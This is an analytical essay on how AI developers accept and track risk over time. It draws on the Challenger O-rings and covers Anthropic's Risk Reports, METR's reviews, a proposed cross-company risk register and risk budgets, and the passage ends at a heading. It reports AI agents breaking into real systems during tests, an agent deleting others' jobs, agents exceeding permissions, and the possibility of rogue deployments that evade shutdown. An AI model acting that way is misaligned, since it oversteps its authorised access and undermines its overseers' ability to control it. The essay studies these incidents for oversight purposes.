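More damage appeared in 1984. Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, calculated that erosion would remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and its tests showed that a ring could still seal after losing 0.095. It concluded that erosion was no reason to stop flying. Erosion, which the design had ruled out, now had a permitted range. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the disaster, objected that erosion was a clue that something was wrong. He argued that a ring that survives unexpected damage has no safety margin, because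 nobody understands why the damage occurs or how bad it could become.

In January 1985, after an unusually cold night, gas got past the main ring in two joints. Thiokol thought the cold had contributed but judged the condition acceptable. In April, gas burned through a main ring and began to damage the backup. In response, NASA's booster manager imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone resolved the problem or justified an exception. He then waived it for six flights in a row.

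The night before Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying at a temperature far lower than any they had experience with. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers reversed it. A joint failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

Staff documented the damage, analysed it and took it through the required reviews, and each acceptance made the next one look reasonable. Vaughan did not find that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, still warned in July 1985 that the problem could kill people. But by then people who wanted to stop flying had to prove that it was unsafe, and their evidence about the effects of cold was incomplete.

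Some acceptance of this kind is unavoidable, because complex machines produce many anomalies, most of them harmless, and a programme that stopped for each one would never fly. Experience is a legitimate way to find out which anomalies matter, but NASA could learn only a limited amount from flights that happened to survive.

### Why a clean record proves little about rare disasters

The chance of n safe flights in a row is again (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the independent chance of disaster on each flight. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians look for the value of p at which such a record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

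(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

When no failures occur in n flights, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, so the bound was 12.5 percent by this approximation and 11.7 percent by exact calculation. The record therefore could not rule out a disaster on one flight in nine. Feynman reported that some NASA managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000, which would have taken about 300,000 safe flights to establish from the record alone. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 70 percent, so even a vehicle this dangerous would probably have had the same early record.

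The same arithmetic applies to AI releases. If developers had made 100 comparable releases without a catastrophe, the upper bound would still be 3 percent per release. A true risk of 0.1 percent would produce such a record 90 percent of the time, and a risk of 1 percent would do so 37 percent of the time. The record is therefore only about 2.5 times as likely under the lower risk, although the higher risk is ten times as large. Actual releases provide even less evidence because they are not comparable. For example, years of safe use of models that could not design a weapon provide almost no evidence about the risk of a model that can.

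For frequent harms, experience is much better evidence, because a developer can check millions of conversations. Anthropic found no worrying misuse in the contractor traffic that ran without its biology classifiers. Since the danger comes from people with bad intentions rather than from random exchanges, the relevant count is the roughly 50,000 people in that traffic, which gives an upper bound of 1 in 17,000. Counting the 133 million exchanges instead would give 1 in 44 million. Even if the contractors were typical of the public, a bound of 1 in 17,000 would allow for 60,000 dangerous people among a billion users.

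### How far the analogy holds for AI

Developers who defend a flaw by comparing a model with its predecessor reason much as NASA's engineers did about O-rings. The engineers were reassured when damage was no worse than earlier flights had survived. OpenAI released Astra even though its reasoning was harder to monitor, partly because the model misbehaved less than Sol. Such a comparison can't show that the earlier level was safe, even if it shows improvement.

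The O-ring case differs from AI releases in important ways. The O-rings had a clear specification of no erosion, and every flight used essentially the same joint. AI developers have never expected a model to be free of misbehaviour, so they often have no original standard from which to measure drift. Each new model may also be better or worse than the last for unrelated reasons. Competition could produce the same pattern without habituation, since a company under pressure may release a flawed model while fully aware of the danger.

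Recent conduct is mixed. OpenAI delayed Astra and withheld GPT-6.1, so it was probably still noticing problems, but it then released GPT-6.2 despite a known problem with its honesty. Anthropic raised its risk rating for known weapons after the classifier failure, so it did not treat finding no misuse as proof of safety. But it also raised other risk ratings while continuing to release models. Two or three decisions per company are too few to establish a trend, particularly when the companies change their tests between releases.

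Following one flaw over several releases would give better evidence. Fable 5, for example, tended to endorse self-harm as a way of coping, and Anthropic left this for future training to correct. If Anthropic reported the same rate in milder language in the next three system cards, with no new evidence that the replies did less harm, that would look much like the history of the O-rings. A falling rate would weaken the comparison. Repeated exceptions to the same rule, with no date for a permanent fix, would resemble the six waivers.

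A company could also test its reviewers. It could take the file on a model it rejected two years ago, remove the names and dates, adjust for differences in ability and safeguards, and give it to people who had not seen it. If they approved the release and could not cite new knowledge to justify the change, the standard would have slipped. Reviewers from outside the industry should judge the same file, because everyone inside a company may have got used to the same risks.

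## How accepted risk can be recorded and checked

Reviewers can compare a new decision with an old one only if someone recorded both. A system card describes one model at its release. Anthropic's Risk Reports of February and August 2026 are closer to a running record, because each covers the whole company and Anthropic can use a new one to correct the last. In August, Anthropic had to correct the February report after discovering a risk it had missed entirely.

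### What the Risk Reports add up

In February, Anthropic described its report as an assessment of the company's "activities as a whole", including models it ran only internally. It analysed Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, in detail and covered most others briefly. When assessing the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, it also examined Sonnet 4, the most capable model with only the lighter set of safeguards. That was sensible, because a less capable model can pose more risk if its safeguards are weaker.

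For each of its four threats, Anthropic considers both marginal and absolute risk. It defines absolute risk as the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Suppose that, on this assumption, Anthropic and four competitors would each pose one unit of risk, for an absolute risk of five. If one competitor's safeguards are so weak that it actually poses ten units, the real total is 14, which neither of Anthropic's measures is meant to capture.

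In February, Anthropic gave its overall judgement in two sentences. It called the risks "low for each of our priority threat models", but said the effects of faster AI progress were difficult to analyse. It then concluded, without combining the threats into one rating, that its continued development and release of models passed a "societal cost-benefit test". According to Mowshowitz's section-by-section account, the August report also rates each threat separately and concludes that the benefits justify continuing, but gives no combined rating.

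This is a weakness in the cost-benefit test, which needs some estimate of the total cost. The benefits are also hard to judge from inside the company. In February, the main benefit Anthropic cited was staying in a position to do useful things, such as safety research and advising governments. It wrote that this argument might carry more weight if the risks rose, so a higher risk rating could lead Anthropic to rely more on the benefits instead of stopping.

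Anthropic couldn't simply have added up its ratings, because the threats overlap. In February, it measured the harm from sabotage by how much sabotage would raise the chance of other catastrophes, for example by half. If those catastrophes had a 2 percent chance per decade, such sabotage would raise it to 3 percent. If the sabotage itself had a 10 percent chance, it would add 0.1 percentage points on average, for a total of 2.1 percent. Adding the two probabilities would instead give 12 percent. Anthropic could still publish a combined range and state its assumptions about the overlap.

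Anthropic also set aside a section of the report to review its past decisions to continue or stop developing models, and any safety goals it had missed. The February report was the first in the series, so it had nothing to review. By August, Anthropic had much to review, including several failures in its safety procedures and a rating it now considered wrong.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August because of incidents in hacking tests, although it thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic had its own model, Mythos 5, review the draft, and the review described the change as "genuinely contested inside the company". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and the review took 24 minutes.

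Mythos 5 wrote that the misalignment section was largely faithful but that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Its review also criticized Anthropic for completely redacting one of the most informative incidents when it could have published a less detailed version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fully addressing them. A developer's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, particularly on whether such models are trustworthy. The review was still useful because outsiders learned of an internal disagreement and a redacted incident.

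Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could not justify rating the risk from misalignment "very low", because it rated one part of that risk "low" and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. That part is deliberately engineered misalignment, such as someone secretly corrupting a model's training. The two ratings don't strictly conflict, because Anthropic used the "low" rating to justify confining its main analysis to misalignment that arises by accident. An estimate of the total risk from misalignment has to include both kinds.

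Anthropic also raised its rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low" because it had found a mistake in its February assessment, whereas it raised the misalignment rating to allow for uncertainty. The two changes look identical in a table of ratings, so a useful record would state whether a rating changed because the danger had grown, the evidence had weakened or someone had corrected an error.

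### Eleven months without biology filters

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology filters did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors talked to its models and rated their answers. Most could have open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less skilled attackers described in Anthropic's lower weapons threshold.

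The failure was organisational, because staff had applied an arrangement meant for internal use to a large group of outside contractors. Anthropic's February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It did list manual vetting of users exempt from the filters as a safeguard, but Anthropic had not vetted the contractors, who were exempt in practice.

Once it knew, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had written on the platforms during those months. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises to test the safeguards. Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and 30 of the 378, chosen at random. They found a few conversations that could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses, but no clearly worrying misuse.

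The reading of the 62 is reassuring, but the sample of 30 is weaker evidence. If 35 of the 378 test transcripts had concealed real misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about one time in twenty. The result also depends on how much the automated search missed. Anthropic is probably right to consider it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and it expects that building a weapon would take sustained help.

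In April 2026, Anthropic discovered only after an outside tip that a few contractors had also been using models on the platforms beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without the biology filters, even though Anthropic was withholding that model from the public. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

When Anthropic revised its February rating, it also wrote that the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The company had been running the risk from the missing filters for most of a year. Nobody with authority knew about that risk, so nobody had accepted it, and even a complete record of accepted risks would have left it out.

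### Searching for what the record lacks

The February report had another gap, which Anthropic discovered only in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in July and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff later came across while gathering material for METR. In these they found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

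In February, Anthropic wrote that its security monitoring had detected no incident that could conceivably involve an AI pursuing a seriously misaligned goal. The January incident may not contradict this, because the statement covered only what Anthropic had detected and the testers had told the model it was in a simulation. But the people assessing Opus 4.6 did not know that an early version of it had broken into someone else's computers a few weeks earlier.

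In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar pointed out that the company began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and questioned whether Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The timing supports that doubt. It also suggests that one company's disclosure can lead another to find its own problems.

After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. A search that missed half of all such incidents would have found all four only one time in 16, so this one probably missed few in the material it covered. It could not detect incidents in unlogged activity. ai.rud.is reports a separate case in which an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored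 set agents to work on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic found out when one agent deleted a large number of other jobs.

A record of risks should therefore also show where staff looked for problems, when they looked, and how often their search method finds problems that testers have planted. Readers could then see which areas nobody had examined. Anthropic's policy includes a similar plan for its internal work, which it calls "eyes on everything". The company would keep central logs of all critical development activity and use AI to look for problems in them. It has promised to do this once its models reach the automated research threshold, but the missing filters and the January break-in both predate that point.

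### METR's outside checks

Outsiders began checking Anthropic's risk assessments before the Risk Reports existed. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a trial assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, along with an internal review and a review by METR. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6, with access to the unredacted text. METR's later checks differ in what they covered and what it could see.

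| METR's check | Subject | Access | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, May 2026 | One section of Anthropic's February report | The report and some unpublished material | The report did not adequately support its "very low" rating |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Agents used inside four companies | The companies took part, and METR also ran its own tests | Agents could plausibly begin to operate without permission, but not robustly |
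| Misalignment, October 2026 | One section of Anthropic's August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report, and nothing else | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' abilities are limited |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Another section of the August report | A private version and extensive internal data | Risk low, but the early warning threshold plausibly crossed |

After the May review of automated research, Anthropic drafted changes to its report, and METR updated its review to cover them. METR still found significant problems with the rigour of the argument and thought it did not support the conclusion.

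The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is the most useful for the misalignment rating. The reviewers' best guess was that the "low" rating was right. They attributed the low risk mainly to what the models could not yet do, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples left out of the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

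Their reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement, because a rating based on a model's limited ability becomes weaker with every release, while one based on good safeguards can still hold for a more capable model if the safeguards keep up. Anyone recording the October conclusion should therefore attach an expiry condition, such as the arrival of a model much better at acting covertly.

METR's access grew quickly. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but removed nothing. METR saw far more for the November assessment. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move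 faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers can follow much of the reasoning in the October review, but someone who reads only a company's own account is unlikely to discover a filter that the company doesn't know is off. In November, METR could look for such problems, but readers have to take more of its conclusion on trust. Access to raw data is still worthwhile despite this drawback. Anthropic found its fourth break-in because it was preparing such data for METR.

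Anthropic has also let six METR staff members work inside the company. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they received nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October and cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. This is a clear improvement on the terms of the October review, but METR still depends on Anthropic's continued consent. METR is also one small organisation, so any blind spot in its methods may affect all of these checks.

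### Assessing companies instead of models

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot assessment of the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR's main concern was a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without their developer's knowledge or permission. METR wrote that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

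As evidence of what the agents could do, METR (2026) lists eight open-ended challenges, including an attempt to hack METR's own infrastructure, and public information about how AI performs in real work. METR also charted known incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what the user wanted. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a machine-made summary, counts 44 incidents. It also reports that monitors caught more than 80 percent of bad behaviour in artificial scenarios, and that METR concluded agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment but could not make it hard to shut down. METR left out the risk that AI might undermine human control indirectly.

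Internal risk depends on the company as well as the model. The same agent is more dangerous at a developer that monitors less of its work or gives it wider access to sensitive systems. Assessing four companies over the same month also lets a reader compare them on similar terms, which is impossible with reports that have different dates and definitions. But the pilot covered only that month, so a flaw that a company introduced on 17 March would not appear, and nobody had to report afterwards whether the companies had fixed the weaknesses METR found.

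### What a shared register would contain

A shared register could add that follow-up. Each developer would enter its accepted risks in a common format, an outside party would hold the register and look for links between the risks, and every entry would stay on file after the developer had dealt with it.

US agencies already use part of this format in their plans of action and milestones. Anthropic does something similar with its Frontier Safety Roadmap, publishing safety goals and grading its own progress, but it describes the goals as "not hard commitments". An agency's plan is a better model for a register because it sets a completion date for each weakness.

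Incident databases let organisations share lessons, but their quality depends on who writes the entries. The OECD's incident monitor includes AI-generated summaries. Its entry *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) attributes Anthropic's decision not to release Model 2 to concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity, but Anthropic gave a different reason. A developer should therefore write its own entries, and someone else should check them.

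The record for the invented chatbot Larkspur is a reasonable starting point for a single risk. To work across companies, a register needs more.

| Field | What the developer enters | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every place the model runs, including staff, contractors and tests | Anthropic's February assessment left out contractor platforms |
| Safeguard check | When someone last confirmed that each safeguard was running in each place | The biology filters were off for eleven months |
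| Estimate | A range for the yearly chance of a defined harm, with the baseline | Nobody can add up ratings such as "low" |
| Links | Suppliers, methods and likely attackers shared with other entries | Two companies may report the same danger, or each may hold half of it |
| Owner and deadline | A named person, the planned fix and the original date | A fix "in a future model" can slip indefinitely |
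| History | Each change of status or estimate, with the reason | A correction can look the same as a growing danger |
| Discovery | How the problem came to light, and what else staff searched | A chance discovery suggests that more remains to be found |

The original deadline should stay visible when a developer changes it. Otherwise a fix that is always three months away never becomes overdue.

### Merging, closing and reopening entries

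Suppose three developers, Alder, Bramble and Cassia, each file one entry. Alder and Bramble have each found ways to bypass their own biology filters. Cassia's agents sometimes exceed their permissions when controlling industrial equipment. Each figure is the annual chance, in parts per million, that a flaw leads to at least 1,000 deaths.

| Month | What happens | Alder and Bramble | Cassia | Total |
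|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Each developer files an entry | 100 + 60 | 50 | 210 |
| February | The holder finds that the same attackers could use either model, and merges two entries | 120 | 50 | 170 |
| April | Cassia adds a control, an outside tester approves it, and the holder closes the entry | 120 | 5 | 125 |
| July | An audit finds that the control never ran on contractors' machines, and the holder reopens the entry | 120 | 30 | 150 |
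| September | Alder withdraws its model | 60 | 30 | 90 |

In February, the holder estimates that 40 chances per million come from attackers who would succeed with either model. Counting that overlap once gives a total of 120 per million (100 + 60 − 40). If one company's model makes another's more dangerous, merging the entries would instead raise the total above their sum.

A merged entry must keep the original figures and owners. If Bramble alone fixed its filter in February, the total would fall by only 20, since most of its attackers would switch to Alder. Bramble might then argue that the fix was not worth the money, and Alder could argue the same, though less strongly. If both fixed their filters, the total would fall by 120. The holder should therefore keep a deadline for each developer and judge the two fixes together.

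Cassia's closed entry still counts for 5, because a fix rarely removes a risk completely. In July, the holder also has to correct the total for April to July, which was 150, not 125. Any decision that relied on the lower figure needs review. Anthropic made an equivalent correction when it revised its February rating.

Reopened entries would probably be common. Anthropic accidentally let a model's written reasoning influence its rewards in training, which may teach models to hide what they are thinking. It believed several times that it had removed almost all the causes, then found more. It also twice trained models on transcripts it had meant to exclude, from an experiment about deceptive behaviour, partly because filters had been misconfigured for several generations of models. A developer with many reopened entries may be fixing things badly, or it may be checking its fixes more thoroughly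 than others. To tell which, the holder would need to know how much each developer searches for problems.

When a new entry is added, every other developer should also be asked whether the same thing could have happened to it. OpenAI's disclosure in July raised roughly this question for Anthropic. Under the register, each company would have to answer within, say, 30 days and describe what it had checked. These checks may be more useful than the total, because they could uncover flaws that no company had recorded.

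### Secrecy and competition law

A list of every leading developer's unfixed weaknesses would be valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services. AI models might also learn from it. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic withheld specific weaknesses in its internal monitoring from the public August report partly to keep them out of models' training data. The technical details should therefore stay with the developer, where the register holder's inspectors can read them, and the register should contain only what the holder needs to link and total the entries.

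Other developers would receive a general description of each type of failure and how to check for it. The public would see totals, overdue and reopened entries, and the reasons for large changes. If the holder keeps evidence private, it could disclose whether that evidence was important to its conclusions, as METR does. Outsiders could not fully check the total, which is a real drawback, but they would know much more than they do now.

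Competition law is another reason for the companies to share information through an outsider. Rivals that told one another about unreleased models, launch dates or the cost of safeguards could use that information to limit competition, even if they had met to discuss safety. Until 2023, US antitrust agencies had guidance that protected surveys of prices and costs among health care providers if a third party handled the data, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five providers, with no provider accounting for more than a quarter of the figure.

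AI developers would find those conditions hard to meet. So few companies build the most advanced models that a competitor could often guess which company an entry came from, and a three-month delay is far too long for an urgent flaw. Information about how a safeguard failed is less commercially sensitive than prices, so the holder could circulate it quickly and keep launch plans to itself. A law requiring the exchange would protect participants better than informal assurances from regulators.

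### Different scales and missing entries

One company might rate a danger "low" while another puts the same danger at one in 10,000. A common unit helps, but two companies can still use it differently. The holder could ask every developer to estimate the same few invented cases each year. If Bramble's estimates were consistently a tenth of Alder's, the holder would know to adjust their figures before adding them. The comparison would not show which company was right, and there are too few past catastrophes to find out.

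Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify, and that the science of losing control of AI is too young to have settled methods of measurement. Cotra worries that people are planning audits and verification before these claims and methods exist. A register full of precise-looking guesses would make the problem worse, so it could begin with facts that someone can check now, such as whether a filter is running, how much internal work the monitors cover and whether a fix is late. Developers would give wide ranges for probabilities, or file an incident without a probability and describe it in terms of deception and overreach, as METR does.

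The more serious threat to a register is that developers leave things out. An honest entry can delay a release, attract regulators and upset investors, while leaving a risk out usually has no consequences. If a concealed flaw had a 10 percent chance of coming to light, even California's maximum fine of $1 million would mean an expected cost of only $100,000, far less than a short delay to a major product would cost. Honest companies could also look worse than secretive ones. The Next Web notes that no competitor has published anything comparable to Anthropic's disclosures about its safeguards.

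US pilots can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes their names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly. The rules for a register of AI risks could likewise reduce penalties for flaws that developers report themselves and raise them steeply for flaws they conceal. Reporting a danger shouldn't excuse a company that then ignores it. Random inspections would still be necessary, and inspectors could compare the register with complaints from employees.

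### Who could hold it

The Frontier Model Forum has the technical contacts and could start soonest, but its members would be reporting on themselves to their own association. METR is more independent and experienced, but it can see only what companies agree to show it. A public regulator could require entries and punish omissions. California already requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's AI Office receives the full documents of companies that sign its code, but neither arrangement produces a combined total.

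A regulator is therefore the best holder of the register, with evaluators like METR checking entries inside the companies. Anthropic's own policy supports part of this, since it favours third-party governance of all relevant frontier developers and similar standards of evidence across countries. But a government's intelligence agencies would be interested in the register, and foreign developers would have good reason to fear that those agencies might learn of their weaknesses. The law would have to keep the register separate from the agencies. European and American holders could exchange descriptions of failures and overlapping entries without sharing their complete files.

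Some developers would refuse to take part or would be outside the jurisdiction of every participating country. Leaving them out would make the total too low, so the holder should write entries for them from public tests, with wider ranges. The holder could never be sure of closing entries for models that anyone can download, including the leading Chinese ones, because copies without the latest safeguards would remain in use.

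## How total accepted risk could be capped

A shared register would track the total accepted risk but would not stop a release from adding to it. That would require a limit set in advance, such as a risk budget, which fixes how much risk is acceptable over a period. Each decision to accept a risk uses up part of the budget. Once it is used up, developers may not accept further risks until they have reduced existing ones or a new period begins.

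A risk threshold for each release does not limit the total, because each new release adds its own allowance. If each model may carry a risk of up to 0.01 percent a year, ten models may together carry 0.1 percent and a hundred about 1 percent. Under a total budget of 0.1 percent a year, the eleventh model would have to wait even if it was no riskier than the first ten.

### Error budgets in software

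In *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), Google engineers describe a budget of this kind for online services. A team first sets a reliability target, such as answering 99.9 percent of requests correctly over four weeks. The remaining 0.1 percent is the error budget. If the service receives 100 million requests in that time, 100,000 may fail, and a faulty update that causes 30,000 failures uses 30 percent of the budget. Under a sample policy that Google later published, a team that has overspent its budget for the past four weeks stops all releases and changes, except urgent fixes and security patches, until the service is back within its target.

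Monitoring software counts the failures, so nobody has to estimate them. The rule is internal, and a senior executive settles disputes about it, but managers agree to the freeze before they know which product it will delay, which makes it harder to argue for an exception later.

A budget for catastrophes would have to count estimated risks instead of past failures, because its purpose is to prevent even the first one. Google also wants teams to use their budgets, since a service that never fails is probably changing too slowly. That makes sense when a failure means a web page doesn't load, but no AI developer should treat spare catastrophic risk as something to use up. A cap would therefore have to be combined with a duty like ALARP to keep reducing risk below it.

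### Changes to nuclear plants

A closer precedent is how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assesses a nuclear plant owner's request to change the plant's licence, such as how often staff must test a pump. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, the NRC considers both the risk the change would add and the plant's total risk, measured mainly by the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core.

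| Added chance of core damage, per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| More than 10 in a million | It normally refuses to consider the change |
| 1 to 10 in a million | It considers the change if the plant's total is below 100 in a million |
| Less than 1 in a million | It considers the change without requiring a calculated total, unless the total may be well above 100 in a million |

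Suppose a plant starts at 40 in a million and its owner proposes a series of changes that each add 5. The first eleven bring the total to 95. The twelfth fails because it would bring the total to 100, even though it adds no more risk than the first did.

An owner could try to avoid these limits by dividing a large change into small ones. A change that adds a risk of 20 in a million is too big to consider, but 25 changes that add 0.8 in a million each would all fall in the bottom row. The guide therefore requires owners and reviewers to track the accumulated effect of earlier changes. Owners may combine a change that adds risk with one that reduces it. Besides meeting the limits, each change must preserve safety margins and several independent layers of protection.

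Engineers can calculate the total risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators, for which the industry has decades of records. Even so, the NRC treats its limits as approximate and examines a request to change a plant more closely as the calculated risk approaches a limit. It can enforce the limits because the owner needs its approval before making the change, its inspectors work at every plant, and it can order a reactor to shut down.

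### Tradable emission limits

In 1990, the US Congress capped the total sulphur dioxide that power plants owned by many different companies could emit. The cap eventually fell to 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what they emitted in 1980. Each allowance permits one ton of emissions, and at the end of the year a plant's owner must hand over one allowance for every ton the plant emitted. An owner who falls short pays an automatic fine, originally $2,000 for each excess ton, and loses the same number of allowances from the next year's supply.

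Owners may trade allowances, which makes the cuts cheaper without changing total emissions. Suppose two plants each emit 100 tons and hold allowances for 70. Cutting a ton costs $100 at the first plant and $500 at the second. If each cuts 30 tons, the cuts cost $18,000 in total. If the first cuts 60 and sells its 30 spare allowances to the second, the cuts cost $6,000. The plants emit 140 tons either way.

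The emissions trading scheme depends on instruments that continuously measure what leaves the smokestacks. AI developers have no such instrument for risk. Suppose a developer has an allowance of 0.02 percent and a model whose true risk is 0.02 percent, but it estimates the risk at 0.01 percent and sells the other half of its allowance. If the buyer uses what it bought, the true total exceeds the cap by 0.01 percentage points, even though every developer appears to be within its allowance. The more a developer underestimates its risk, the more allowance it would have to sell.

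A cap also has no effect if the authority sets it too high. When the EU started its carbon market in 2005, governments gave out more allowances than companies needed, and by 2007 their price had fallen almost to zero.

### Dividing 0.1 percent among fifty releases

Suppose a government allowed AI a total catastrophic risk of 0.1 percent a year and divided it equally among five developers, each with ten releases. Each release could then carry a risk of 0.002 percent a year, or 1 in 50,000. By the 3/n rule, showing through trials alone that a release met this limit would take about 150,000 system-years without a failure. Fifty systems running continuously would need 3,000 years to reach that total.

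Developers would have to rely on estimates instead, and a rare published example is too wide to show whether the risk fits within the budget. Anthropic's range for a disaster with a novel weapon is equivalent to between 0.0005 and 0.2 percent a year. The low end would use a two-hundredth of the budget and the high end twice the budget, and someone would still have to decide how much of that risk to attribute to AI.

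Adding up the fifty risks would not understate the chance of a catastrophe, as long as each estimate included the dangers of combining that model with others.

A budget would also give developers a reason to withdraw old models, which a threshold applied only at release does not. If the fifty releases stayed in service while developers added fifty more the next year, each of the hundred could carry a risk of only 0.001 percent. A developer that retired a model would get that model's share of the budget back, and one that replaced a model would need more budget only for any added risk.

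### What a cap could count instead

Until risk estimates improve, a regulator could cap a model's exposure, meaning how many people use it, how many tasks it performs and which systems it can reach. Exposure contributes to risk and is easier to measure, because developers know these details. A cap would work well for everyday harms, which grow roughly in proportion to use. It would protect less well against deliberate catastrophe, which one user may be able to cause, unless it restricted access to people the developer has checked, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

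A limit on the number of advanced systems in service would be simple to understand, and a developer at the limit would have to retire one system before releasing another. But each developer would then want every system to be as capable and widely used as possible. The rule would also have to define what counts as one system. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and counting them as one system would ignore the difference in safeguards, which matters most.

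Computing power once looked like the easiest thing to limit. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators could track which companies were training larger models because this took huge amounts of scarce computing power and energy, and the size of a training run roughly predicted the model's abilities. The link between training size and ability has since weakened. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that, so a cap that used the same definition would miss many of these models.

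Known severe flaws may be the best place to start, because an inspector can check them. Capping the number of open flaws would discourage developers from looking for them, so it would be better to count only flaws that remain open after their original deadline. For example, a developer with more than three overdue severe flaws could be barred from releasing a more capable model until it fixed enough of them. An outside body would have to rate the flaws and approve the deadlines, or developers would call every flaw minor and give themselves years to fix it. This cap would resemble an error budget, but it would leave out unknown flaws, which may account for most of the catastrophic risk.

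### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits on capability itself. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower value means better prediction. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half, as in guessing a coin toss, would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

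Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mostly emerge as models get better at prediction, however the developer achieves this. He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores, although this gave competitors a clearer view of its progress.

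Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman argue that careful developers need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and report that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

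The proposal has an advantage over release rules because developers can measure loss during training, so a limit could apply before their own staff begin to use the model. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, where release rules would not have applied.

Perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its models' perplexity per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 105. If the first company divides the passage into 130 tokens and the second into 150, their losses per token are 0.81 and 0.70, and the second model appears to have reached the limit. Measuring loss per character on the same unpublished text would solve this particular problem.

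### Kaplan's reply

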